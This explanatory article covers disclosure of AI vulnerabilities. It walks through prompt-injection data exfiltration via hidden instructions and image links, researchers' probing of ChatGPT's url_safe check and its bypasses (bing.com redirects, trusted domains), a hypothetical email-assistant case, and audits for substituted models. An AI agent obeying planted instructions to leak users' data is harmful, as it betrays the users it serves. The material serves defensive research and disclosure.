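# Disclosing AI vulnerabilities: hidden restrictions, vendor responses and the timing of publication

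## What is an AI vulnerability, and how is one normally disclosed?

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a computer system break its own security rules, for example by showing one customer's data to another. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* uses a similar definition, which covers implicit rules as well as explicit ones. CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, mediates between the people who find vulnerabilities and the companies whose products have them. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the finder reports privately to the company and publishes only after a repair or a deadline. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) traces the practice back about 30 years in ordinary software. Makers of chatbots and AI agents (programs in which a language model acts for the user, for example by opening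 web pages or sending email) have inherited it, with some difficulty.

Some vulnerabilities in AI products are ordinary software flaws in the code around the model. Others are in the model's own behaviour. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) describes attacks on the second kind as exploiting patterns learned from data rather than instructions that a person wrote. There may therefore be no faulty line of code to correct.

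"Flaw" is a broader term than "vulnerability". Cattell and colleagues apply it to any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits. A hiring model that scores one group of applicants unfairly has a flaw, though many security teams would not call it a vulnerability. Usage is not settled. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting form, defines both "vulnerability" and "hazard" as conditions that may lead to an incident, and distinguishes them only by which profession uses each term. The choice of word matters because many vendors reward reports of vulnerabilities and send reports of other flaws elsewhere.

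### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and data exfiltration

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them as if the user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has added invisible text telling the model to approve the application, and the model approves it.

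A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give output its safeguards should block. A customer who coaxes a shop's polite chatbot into swearing has jailbroken it. The customer is getting around the shop's rules, and nobody else need be involved, whereas the job applicant with the invisible text is working against the recruiter, who has done nothing unusual.

Data exfiltration is sending private data out of a system to someone who should not have it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an AI browser agent to summarise unread email, one message contains instructions to forward tax documents to a stranger, and the agent forwards them. The attacker uses prompt injection to exfiltrate the documents. This combination is common. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026)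 reports that most attacks the company sees against ChatGPT try to take secret information from a conversation and pass it to a third party.

### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the text typed into the field, so the database cannot interpret that text as a command.

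David C argues that language models have no place for such a barrier. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it predicts the next token from everything so far. Developers can label the untrusted part, train the model to give the user's instructions priority, or run a detector over incoming text. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but none gives the model a built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. In its post on Atlas, OpenAI similarly called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

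His advice is to assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model and to limit the damage with ordinary code. A model processing email from strangers should have access only to tools that its owner would give a stranger. OpenAI describes a safeguard of this type in ChatGPT: when the system detects that the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, it either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission. Such a safeguard is a restriction, a limit that the vendor places on what its system will do, and users may run into it during work unrelated to an attack.

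### One report from discovery to publication

The stages below follow CERT/CC's list, which adapts ISO/IEC 30111, an international standard for handling vulnerabilities. The researcher, product and numbers are made up.

Ines is testing Postbird, an email assistant that runs on its maker's servers. She opens two accounts and fills one with made-up messages. She finds that a hidden instruction in an incoming email can make the assistant send the subject lines of other messages back to the sender. She does not access any real customer's mail, in line with CERT/CC's advice to minimise potential harm to others. The attack succeeds in 12 of 20 tries.

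Ines then writes privately to Postbird. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel recommend that a report identify the system and the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. For flaws in a model's output, they also want the report to state how often the bad output appears. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues that they also need to know the model's version and how the tester accessed it, since they offer the same model through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Postbird acknowledges her report two days later. If nobody had replied, Ines could have asked a coordinator such as CERT/CC to step in.

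Postbird's security team then triages the report, which means checking that it is accurate and ranking it against the others in the queue. Many reports fail at this point because they describe a known problem or leave out what the team needs to reproduce the problem. Postbird's engineers get the attack to work in 9 of 20 attempts and give the report high priority.

To fix this, the company trains the model on similar emails so that it ignores them more often, and adds a rule in code that stops the assistant from writing to any address the user has never written to. Both changes are mitigations, which means they block or weaken the attack without necessarily removing its cause. Postbird then asks Ines to retest, which is the reporter's job in CERT/CC's table of roles. She sends the same email 20 times, and the attack fails every time.

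Postbird and Ines publish on the same day, the company with a short advisory and Ines with an account of what she found. This is the standard arrangement at HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive outsiders' reports. The two sides agree their plans in advance, publish simultaneously where possible and remove private information. Real cases are often less orderly. According to an earlier edition of CERT/CC's guide, the phases of disclosure can recur or come out of order, as when several companies receive the same report and each has to validate it.

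The last item is a CVE, a public identifier for a known vulnerability. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, manages the system and authorises other organisations to issue identifiers within their own areas. A full entry in the US National Vulnerability Database also records the affected product, the type of weakness and a severity score, so a company can check whether it uses a vulnerable product. Postbird may well never get a CVE, because Cattell and colleagues found that they are rare for hosted services. Without one, a customer who searched for Postbird would find no trace of Ines's report.

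### Silence, immediate publication and deadlines

Ines had other choices. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* describes four, and the first is to tell nobody. Some finders stay silent, hoping that attackers will not find the same vulnerability, and some vendors enforce silence through non-disclosure agreements. It is hard to know whether this works, because the vulnerabilities are by definition hidden. A vendor may also fix the vulnerability and tell only its customers, which is impractical for a product that millions of people use.

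In full disclosure, the finder publishes everything, usually with a working demonstration and sometimes without warning the vendor. Supporters say this lets users learn the real extent of the problem and demand action, and lets other researchers confirm the finding. However, it puts users at risk until a repair is available. Limited disclosure is meant to reduce that risk by telling users enough to protect themselves while withholding the demonstration and other technical details.

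Coordinated disclosure delays publication, and the delay needs a limit. Someone else may find the same vulnerability, and leaks become more likely as time passes and more people learn of it. Evidence that attackers are already using the vulnerability is a strong reason to publish sooner. Vendors also have their own motives for postponing an awkward announcement. A deadline gives them time to work on a repair but stops them from delaying indefinitely. The security firm HiddenLayer, for instance, publishes an advisory 60 days after the discovery of a vulnerability, with a 30-day extension in special circumstances. CERT/CC gives no ideal number of days because it sees no optimal formula for minimising harm, since early notice without a remedy can help attackers. Practice among AI researchers varies a good deal.

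### Where AI systems differ from ordinary software

Ines's retest is weaker evidence than it looks. A language model can answer the same request differently from one run to the next, so an attack has a success rate. Suppose Postbird's changes cut that rate from about 50% to 5%. If each run is independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so Ines would quite often mistake a partial fix for a complete one. To rule out a success rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, she would need 59 failures in a row, and to rule out 1% or more she would need 299. Ordinary software also has intermittent faults, but a tester can usually show whether a given input triggers the fault. Cattell and colleagues point out that models lack distinct "exploited" and "non-exploited" states, which makes such judgements difficult. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders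 for accepted reports, deals with this variation by requiring a prompt injection to work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026).

Ines also cannot know which version of the model she was testing. Postbird runs on the company's servers, and the company can replace the model overnight without telling anyone. When OpenAI described its December 2025 security update to Atlas, its AI browser, it had already rolled out the newly trained model to all users, who had no patch to install or postpone. This is good for safety because, as CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* notes, providers of hosted software can often get a repair to most customers quickly. But researchers lose evidence they would have if the program ran on their own computers, where Ines could keep the old version and compare it with the new one. As Cattell and colleagues observe, users of most commercial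 models cannot see which version they have, and after the repair nobody outside the company can reproduce the problem. Any web service has this drawback, but AI models that people can download and run themselves do not. A hosted AI model's output also varies, so if the attack worked on Friday and fails on Monday, the vendor may have blocked it or changed the model for some unrelated reason, or Ines may simply have had a run of failures.

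Even a real fix may block only some attacks. David C warns against filters that look for known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword the same request endlessly. Training goes further. OpenAI trains its browser agent against attacks that its own automated attacker discovers, aiming to make the agent resist whole classes of attack, but it expects adversaries to adapt and new classes to appear. A thorough retest of Postbird would therefore include reworded emails as well as the original. The company's rule about unfamiliar addresses works however an email is worded, but it doesn't stop an email that tells the assistant to delete messages. CERT/CC acknowledges that for AI systems it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean.

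One technique may also work on several companies' products. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services affected by one jailbreak, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and seven affected by another. Each jailbreak used nearly the same wording on every service. CERT/CC reported that various vendors had changed their services in response, but the only vendor statement it could print came from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which considered the problem a traditional jailbreak and not a vulnerability in its system's architecture. Prompt injection also affects products from different vendors. Brave, a browser company that had earlier disclosed a flaw in a competitor's AI browser, warned that all AI-powered browsers are open to it (Fortune, 2025).

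This makes coordination harder. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found that companies do not by default pass on the reports they receive, so the finder has to notify each affected vendor separately, often on forms that require different information. If Ines's technique also works on three rival assistants, publishing her write-up on the day Postbird finishes its repair could expose those assistants' customers.

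### Three meanings of "undocumented"

People call a restriction "undocumented" in three different situations, and Postbird's rule about unfamiliar addresses can illustrate each of them.

The company might add the rule without announcing it. Users would then see only that the assistant had stopped writing to new addresses. Ines would first have to show that a restriction was the cause, rather than a malfunction or chance.

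A company might also announce a change without stating the new rule, for instance in a release note about better protection against malicious email. OpenAI did this when it described the December 2025 Atlas update, mentioning "strengthened surrounding safeguards" alongside the new model but not specifying which actions those safeguards now block. A vendor may have a good reason to withhold the exact rule, since it may help an attacker get around the restriction. Researchers then know that something changed but have to test the system to find out what it now blocks.

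Finally, Postbird might publish the exact rule on a help page while the assistant drops the forbidden message without telling the user. The restriction is technically documented, but that does not help a customer who has never seen the page and will probably blame the recipient or the model. Even a customer who knows the rule cannot tell from the screen whether it blocked a particular message.

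## How do researchers work out a restriction that nobody has documented?

Researchers can investigate an undocumented restriction by sending hundreds of messages and comparing the results. For example, OpenAI added a link check to ChatGPT in December 2023 without explaining how it decided which links were safe, and outsiders spent about two years trying to work that out. OpenAI published a rule in January 2026, so the outsiders' guesses can be compared with it.

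### ChatGPT's link check

The check dealt with a known form of data exfiltration. When an answer from ChatGPT contained an image link, the user's browser fetched the image from the server in the link. Such a link can carry extra text, which the server's owner can read in a log. An attacker who got a prompt injection into the conversation could therefore have ChatGPT write an image link containing the user's private data, and the browser would send the data to the attacker's server without the user clicking anything.

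Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, had reported this to OpenAI months earlier. In December 2023 he demonstrated the attack one day and found it partly blocked the next, as he recounts in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. Looking at the traffic between his browser and OpenAI's servers, he saw that the web app now sent an image's address to a service named url_safe before displaying the image. The service returned "true" or "false", and if it returned "false", the browser never contacted the server hosting the image.

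This was direct evidence of a restriction, whereas a missing image alone could have come from a slow server or a badly formed link. The reply included no reason for the verdict, so Rehberger looked for one by trying 36 nearly identical addresses on his own website, one for each letter and digit. Nine passed. He could not see why the address ending in "a.png" was judged safe and the one ending in "d.png" was not.

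He suggested that "maybe" ChatGPT was checking whether the image's address was already in the index of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. He also hoped that a language model was not making the decision alone. Either an index lookup or a language model could explain nine passes out of 36, since an index may hold only some of a site's pages, and a model can give different verdicts on inputs that look the same to a person. If he had sent each address 20 times and the verdicts had changed between tries, a simple index lookup would have become unlikely. Consistent verdicts would have been weaker evidence, because some automated classifiers also give the same verdict every time.

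The security company Imperva later sent its own text straight to the same service, as it describes in *From ChatBot To SpyBot*. The service approved any text that the user had already put into the conversation, even if it was not a valid web address. This included text in custom instructions, the preferences that a user saves for all chats. Imperva concluded that the check was essentially a text search for the address in the conversation.

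The invalid addresses are the most useful part of this experiment because a text search explains why a meaningless string passed, while a search index or a website-rating service does not. An index would have no entry for the string, and a rating service would have nothing to rate. Imperva also found exceptions. A bare domain with nothing after it always passed, but an unfamiliar subdomain (the part in front of the main name) did not. Google's main domain passed with any subdomain, and OpenAI's passed with any subdomain and any path.

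Imperva's tests show that appearing in the conversation was enough for an address to be approved. They are weaker evidence that it was necessary, because the exceptions passed some other way, possibly through an index lookup. The text search also doesn't easily explain Rehberger's result, since it would require that nine of his 36 addresses had appeared in his conversation and the other 27 had not. OpenAI may also have changed the rule between the two experiments.

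A third group, at the security company Tenable, reported another gap in 2025. *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* reports that addresses on bing.com always passed. Bing's search results use bing.com links that forward the visitor to the listed site, so an attacker whose site was in the results could use an approved address to reach an unapproved one. Tenable took url_safe to be a test of whether a website was trustworthy or malicious, but a short list of domains that OpenAI had decided to trust would also explain the observation. Testing two obscure sites, one harmless and one known to be malicious, would have helped to distinguish these explanations, since a list would treat both alike.

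In Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, Rehberger describes finding two more trusted domains, windows.net and apache.org. The first includes storage that Microsoft's cloud customers can rent, so readers can tell little from the domain name about who controls a particular address. Both finds fit well with the explanation that OpenAI keeps a list of trusted domains. However, nobody outside OpenAI could see the whole list, and Rehberger asked the company to publish it.

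### Comparing the guesses with OpenAI's rule

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) states that ChatGPT may load an address automatically if a crawler with no access to users' conversations has already found that exact address on the public web. The table compares the earlier guesses with this rule.

| Guess | Fit with the rule of January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embrace The Red: the check consults a search index, perhaps Bing's | Right about an index, wrong about whose |
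| Imperva: the address must already appear in the conversation | A different rule, though it may survive as a second way to pass |
| Tenable: the check tests whether a site is trustworthy | Wrong; the rule concerns whether an address is public, and a public page can be malicious |
| Several researchers: some domains always pass | Not part of the published rule, which matches whole addresses |

In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger reviewed his own guess and noted that OpenAI uses its own index, not Bing's. He added that, as far as he understands, an address the user types into a message also counts as safe for that chat. Imperva found something similar, but its version of the rule covered any text from the user.

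All of these grades are provisional, because the published rule describes ChatGPT in early 2026 and the guesses were about earlier versions. Rehberger dates one set of changes to around August 2025. Imperva may have correctly described the rule in force at the time. Rehberger's guess may have been wrong in December 2023 and become roughly right later. He deserves credit for thinking of an index, but the 2026 rule does not confirm that an index produced his nine passes.

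The researchers' observations have held up better than their explanations. Tenable's report that bing.com always passed was useful to OpenAI whether the cause was a list or a reputation score, because the company could check its own code. With his 36 addresses, Rehberger also showed that someone could still leak small amounts of data slowly, and he thinks this weakness remains under the new rule.

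Even a vendor's own account can leave the rule unclear. The ChatGPT safeguard against sending conversation data to third parties, mentioned earlier, is this same link check, which OpenAI now calls Safe Url. A reader of the company's March 2026 description might think the system searches each address for the user's data. Under the rule from January, though, the system can stop an address simply because the crawler has never seen it, even if the address contains no private data. Researchers who knew only the safeguard's purpose would predict some of its decisions wrongly.

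### Reading traffic and changing one thing at a time

Rehberger first read the app's network traffic. Web browsers have built-in tools that list the requests a page makes, so he could see url_safe's result separately from anything ChatGPT wrote. This matters because a language model may refuse a request without giving the real reason, or make up a false one.

Microsoft dealt with the same problem in Bing Chat by using a Content-Security-Policy, a set of instructions that a website sends to the browser about which outside servers it may contact. Anyone can read those instructions, but url_safe's logic stayed on OpenAI's servers, and only the query and the result passed through the browser. In 2025 Embrace The Red reported that the check was no longer visible in the browser. Researchers could still see whether an image appeared and whether a request reached a server they controlled, but they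 could no longer query the service as Imperva had.

Researchers can also use traffic to see where a restriction applies. In December 2023 the iOS app had no such check, and Rehberger explained that OpenAI would have to add it to each app separately because the app itself made the request. A researcher who tested only the website would have overestimated the protection, and testing only the iOS app would have led them to conclude that OpenAI had done nothing.

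The second method is to change one feature of a request and keep everything else the same. Suppose Ines, from the earlier example, notices that the email assistant Postbird no longer sends certain messages. She suspects that it blocks unfamiliar recipients, but the blocked messages also contained suspicious wording. She can try four combinations:

| | Ordinary wording | Suspicious wording |
|---|---|---|
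| Familiar recipient | Sent | Sent |
| Unfamiliar recipient | Blocked | Blocked |

These results indicate that the rule depends on the recipient and not on the wording she tried. If Postbird had blocked only the bottom right combination, the rule would depend on both. The top left combination is a control, since a failure there would suggest that Postbird was broken or that Ines had reached a usage limit. Imperva made similar comparisons when it tried a bare domain, then a subdomain, then addresses with a path.

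Ines should also mix the order of her tests. If she sends all the ordinary messages on Monday and all the suspicious ones on Tuesday, an update on Monday night will look like an effect of the wording. If she alternates them, an update will affect both groups. She should also use accounts with similar histories, because a vendor may treat an account differently after a run of suspicious requests.

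### How many repetitions are enough?

Repeating a request can reveal what type of restriction is blocking it. Ordinary code with a fixed rule tends to block a given message every time, whereas a model that has learned to refuse may block it 13 times out of 20. Inconsistent blocking is harder to interpret because chance alone produces differences between groups of requests.

Suppose Postbird successfully sends 80% of ordinary messages, with the rest failing for unrelated reasons. Ines suspects that an undocumented filter cuts this to 65% when a message mentions an invoice. She needs to choose how often she is willing to be wrong. The usual choice is a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none (5% two-sided significance) and an 80% chance of noticing a difference of the expected size (80% power). A standard formula for the number of requests in each group is:

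n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.80, p₂ is 0.65 and p̄ is their average, 0.725. The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 come from the chosen significance and power. The first term in the brackets is about 1.238 and the second about 0.524. The square of their sum, the top line, is about 3.10. Dividing by 0.15 squared, or 0.0225, gives 137.9. Ines needs about 138 requests with the word "invoice" and 138 without it, or 276 in total.

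With 20 requests in each group, she would notice the difference a little under one time in five. Smaller differences take many more requests to detect, and she would need about 505 per group to tell 80% from 72.5%. The formula also assumes that the requests are independent, which is doubtful if she sends them all in one conversation or if the service stores and reuses earlier answers. And if she tests 20 words that have no effect, she should expect about one of them to look significant by chance.

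### Comparing the website with the API

Many vendors offer a model through both a website and an API, which lets a developer's program send requests directly. If the same request succeeds through the API but fails on the website, the restriction may be in the layers the website adds rather than in the model.

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, tried this with Gemini and ChatGPT. They wrote 100 statements on sensitive subjects, 20 in each of five categories, including religion, politics and hate speech. They sent each statement once to each product's website and once to its API, and collected all 400 responses from California during a week in October 2025. Two of the authors then compared each website response with the matching API response and judged together which was more moderated, for instance because it refused or added warnings. Two language models, GPT-4o and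 Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the same pairs.

| Judge | Gemini: website more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: website more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently more restrictive. Every row points that way, but the strength of the evidence depends heavily on the judge. If the two directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as GPT-4o's 18 to 9 would occur by chance about 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as its 18 to 13 nearly half the time. The human judges' splits are smaller still. Only Claude Haiku's verdicts show a difference that chance cannot readily explain, and Haiku agreed with the human judges on ChatGPT's moderation in just 14% of cases.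 A separate classifier that labelled responses individually found the opposite pattern for Gemini, where 89% of API responses were moderated, compared with 78% of website responses.

The design also leaves other explanations open. The team collected one response per statement from each route, so it cannot tell ordinary variation between runs from a difference in policy. It put its standard opening instruction in the API's system prompt (a field for the developer's instructions) but at the start of the user's message on the website, and a model may treat the two differently. Gemini's API responses were 34% longer than its website responses, while ChatGPT's website responses were 98% longer than its API responses. This suggests that the two routes use different settings, and a judge may mistake a short answer for a censored one.

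Lipphardt and colleagues acknowledge that including a set of harmless statements would have helped. If the website also answered questions about gardening more cautiously, a filter for sensitive subjects would be an unlikely cause. Sending each statement ten times through each route would also have helped. The study is a good reason for researchers to report which route they used, but it is weak evidence of a hidden moderation policy.

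### Detecting a substituted model

A change in behaviour may also mean that a different model is answering. Companies that sell access to models can save money by quietly switching to a smaller model or a quantised one, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory. A researcher who overlooks this may attribute the new model's refusals to a new filter. Researchers try to detect such a switch with statistical audits, which usually compare the service's responses with those of a trusted copy of the advertised model.

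Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested the simpler methods and found most of them weak. Asking a model for its name reveals at most its family, and a model instructed to claim another name often does. Trained classifiers were right only about half the time when deciding whether text came from an original model or its quantised version. Standard exams also barely distinguished the two. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on a test of general knowledge, and its quantised version scored 77.84%.

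A company can also mix models, sending some requests to the advertised one and the rest to the cheaper one. Cai and colleagues tried a test that compares the distributions of two sets of responses. When the quantised model supplied 20% of the responses, the test flagged a substitution about 5% of the time, as often as it would with no substitution.

Log probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each token, were more informative. But many services do not provide them in full, and even a genuine copy of the model gives slightly different numbers on different hardware. Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, secure areas of a processor that can certify which model is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, using one reduced throughput by less than 3%. However, the company selling access would have to agree to use one.

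Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that needs only the text of the responses. The auditor sends a prompt to the service once and to the trusted copy 100 times. The trusted copy then scores all 101 responses by how highly it ranks each of their tokens among the likely choices. If the models are the same, the score of the service's response is equally likely to fall anywhere among the other 100. The auditor repeats this with 100 different prompts and checks whether the positions are spread evenly. Each prompt can be an ordinary question and goes to the service only once, so a dishonest company would find it hard to recognise the audit and behave well while it lasts.

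Zhu and colleagues measured the test's power at every level of substitution from 0% to 100% and summarised it as a score between 0 and 1. The test scored between 0.39 and 0.64 when the substitute was a heavily quantised (4-bit) version of the model. For mildly quantised (8-bit) versions of two of the three models, it scored about 0.05, which means it almost never detected them. It scored between 0.86 and 0.90 when the substitute was the same model with a hidden system prompt that encouraged it to ignore its safeguards. This result is the most relevant to undocumented restrictions, because a vendor can also add a restriction through a hidden system prompt. But the test can only detect a restriction that affects answers to the audit's ordinary questions, so it might miss a filter for one rare subject.

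Honest companies cause a further difficulty because they run the same model in different ways. They may change its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, or penalise repeated words, often without saying so. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, treat all such settings as legitimate and look for individual responses that remain strange under any of them. For each token they calculate its surprisal, s, which is high when the advertised model considered the token unlikely. They compare this with the average surprisal the model would expect at that point, H, and its variance, σ². The score for a whole response is:

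z = Σ(s − H) ÷ √Σσ²

The auditor first chooses the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch centre on zero, to compensate for changes that affect every response, and then counts the responses that still score above 3. The service fails the audit if the count exceeds a threshold derived from running the genuine model under 16 to 19 configurations.

The test's false alarm rate stayed at or below 6.9% across 26 honest services running two open models. When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of raising an alarm in 13 of 16 situations. It had almost no chance in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform and giving long answers. Under the same strict calibration, the rank test from Zhu and colleagues detected none of the 10% substitutions it faced. The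 new test's developers made this comparison and adapted the older test themselves, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

A failed audit needs interpretation, as a side result in Mei and colleagues shows. A service that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones, though it may well have been running the advertised model. The test had detected a difference in how the model was set up, and the auditors knew what the difference was only from the service's documentation.

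The smaller the share of requests affected by a substitution, the more requests it takes to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) derives that the number needed grows roughly as 1/ε in the better case and 1/ε² in the worse case, where ε is the substituted share. Detecting 1% substitution instead of 10% therefore takes about ten times as many requests in the better case and about a hundred times as many in the worse. A restriction that affects only one request in a thousand raises the same problem, unless the researcher can guess which requests trigger it.

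The tests by Zhu's and Mei's teams require a copy of the model that the auditor can run, so they can't be used on closed models such as GPT-5. For those, an auditor can compare a reseller's model with the developer's official API. *KBF* (2026) does this by using the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. It detected all 155 substitutions in its trials and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, but 16 comparisons are too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate as high as 17%.

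*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined resellers that offer models where the official service is expensive or unavailable. The researchers found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and audited three of them in depth. Of 24 model offerings, 11 failed a fingerprint check of the model's identity. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. Some published findings about a model's safety may therefore describe a different model from the one named.

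Comparing a reseller with the official service assumes the official service is genuine. If OpenAI or Google replaced a closed model behind its own API, outsiders would have no independent copy to compare it with. They could save responses to a fixed set of prompts and compare them with later ones. This would reveal a change but not its cause, which might be a new model, a filter, a system prompt or a different temperature.

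### What behaviour cannot show

Researchers can learn little about a vendor's motive from its product's output. Rehberger thought url_safe was probably a fix for the vulnerability he had reported, but noted that he could not be sure. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that companies moderate their websites more strictly to protect their reputations, but say their method cannot distinguish deliberate policy from technical constraints. A company that substitutes a model may be saving money, or it may be moving requests to whichever server is free. Zhang and colleagues call a mismatch between the advertised model and the fingerprint a deceptive claim, but add that it does not establish the operator's intent. They also say that a fingerprint supports an identification without proving it.

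Researchers also learn little from tests about inputs that nobody has tried. Two different rules can produce the same results for every tested address but differ on the next one. Exceptions are especially hard to find by chance. If a researcher tried 1,000 randomly chosen domains and none passed, up to about 0.3% of all domains could still be exempt, which would be a very large number of websites. Researchers found bing.com and windows.net because they had reasons to try them. A careful description of url_safe would therefore have listed the addresses tested and presented the rule as a summary of those results.

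Finally, a rule that was correct when tested may be out of date by the time anyone reads about it. Zhang and colleagues note that a reseller can pass an audit and change models the next day, and four of their 17 had closed by the time of writing. The same applies to ChatGPT's link check. In Embrace The Red's 2026 post, Rehberger suggested further protections for it, but said that he had not tested the feature recently and that OpenAI might already have put some of them in place.

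## How much do vendors explain about their fixes, and does silence help?

A vendor could settle many of these questions by publishing its rule. Vendors that explain their fixes are usually hard to compare with vendors that don't, because their products and flaws differ. The image-link leak is an exception because Rehberger found it in Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. The four companies limited it in ways that revealed very different amounts to outsiders.

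### Microsoft's fix for Bing Chat

Rehberger reported the leak to Microsoft on 8 April 2023, as he recounts in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*. An attacker could plant the prompt injection in a comment or advertisement on a web page the user was discussing with Bing Chat. Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had fixed the leak, although his 2026 post dates the fix to May.

He repeated his earlier attacks and they failed. That alone would have been weak evidence of a fix, but he could also see why they failed. The site now sent browsers a Content-Security-Policy that allowed images from only a few servers, and the four he listed all belonged to Bing. The browser enforces this policy whatever the model writes, so even a successful prompt injection cannot load an image from a server the policy doesn't allow.

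Outsiders can read the policy, so Microsoft did not have to explain this part of its fix. Readers always see the current version, and researchers can look for weak entries in it without attacking anything.

Rehberger wrote that he did not know the full details of the fix and that Microsoft might have taken steps beyond the policy. He also noticed that Bing Chat seemed to have put his test website on a "dirty list". If so, some of his retests could have failed only because Microsoft distrusted his site, and the same attack might still have worked from a new one. He could rule out this explanation for images, but only because he could read the policy.

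Users could see Anthropic's restriction because Claude stopped displaying images automatically and required them to click "Show Image" first. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* records that Rehberger reported the problem on 12 July 2023 and that Anthropic closed the report two weeks later. He worked out the fix from the product's behaviour and thought it imperfect, presumably because a user can still click the button.

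A readable rule can still be flawed. Google's Bard also had a browser policy, which blocked Rehberger's first attempt to load an image from his own server, but Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes a way around it.

### OpenAI's unstated rule

OpenAI took longer to respond and revealed less about its fix. Rehberger reported the leak in April 2023, and the company first marked it "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*. OpenAI introduced url_safe that December but didn't publish its rule, so outsiders had to reconstruct it.

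The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2023) welcomed the fix but called it "a bit weird". OpenAI could have blocked every image from an outside server, a rule that users would understand at once. Instead, the app checked each image with a separate service. Rehberger saw some advantages in a central service, which would let OpenAI watch for attacks and notice patterns, and he hoped that business customers might one day be able to adjust the setting themselves. But he wrote in Embrace The Red that OpenAI would increase confidence in the fix by sharing the details of the check.

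The public received only partial explanations of later changes to the service. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* covers a flaw that Tenable reported in April 2025, in which a link to ChatGPT could carry a prompt that ran as soon as the page opened. It describes the solution in one sentence. OpenAI now protects against automatic submission by using a header that browsers attach to a request to show whether it came from another website. The sentence also says that OpenAI "improved the behavior of safe_url", apparently meaning url_safe, without saying how. A researcher who reads this learns that old test results may no longer hold, but not which ones.

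### The design OpenAI published in January 2026

OpenAI's post of 28 January 2026 came with a longer paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. In the post, OpenAI explains why it did not simply keep a list of trusted websites. Many respectable sites have forwarding links like those on bing.com, so a trusted address can lead to an untrusted one. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings about harmless sites, and people who see too many warnings learn to click through them.

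The company therefore checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. The check has four steps:

1. A crawler, a program that visits web pages much as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds on the public web. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, the system looks for that address in the crawler's index.
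3. If the address matches one in the index, ChatGPT loads it without asking.
4. If it does not match, the system either tells ChatGPT to try another website or shows the user a warning. The warning explains that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation, and the user decides whether to open it.

The argument depends on the crawler never seeing users' conversations. Suppose an attacker owns a weather page that the crawler has already recorded, so ChatGPT can open it. The attacker then uses hidden instructions to tell ChatGPT to add the user's home town to the end of the address. The longer address did not exist until ChatGPT read the user's data, so the crawler is very unlikely to have recorded it. The system stops the request even if the attacker's site has an excellent reputation.

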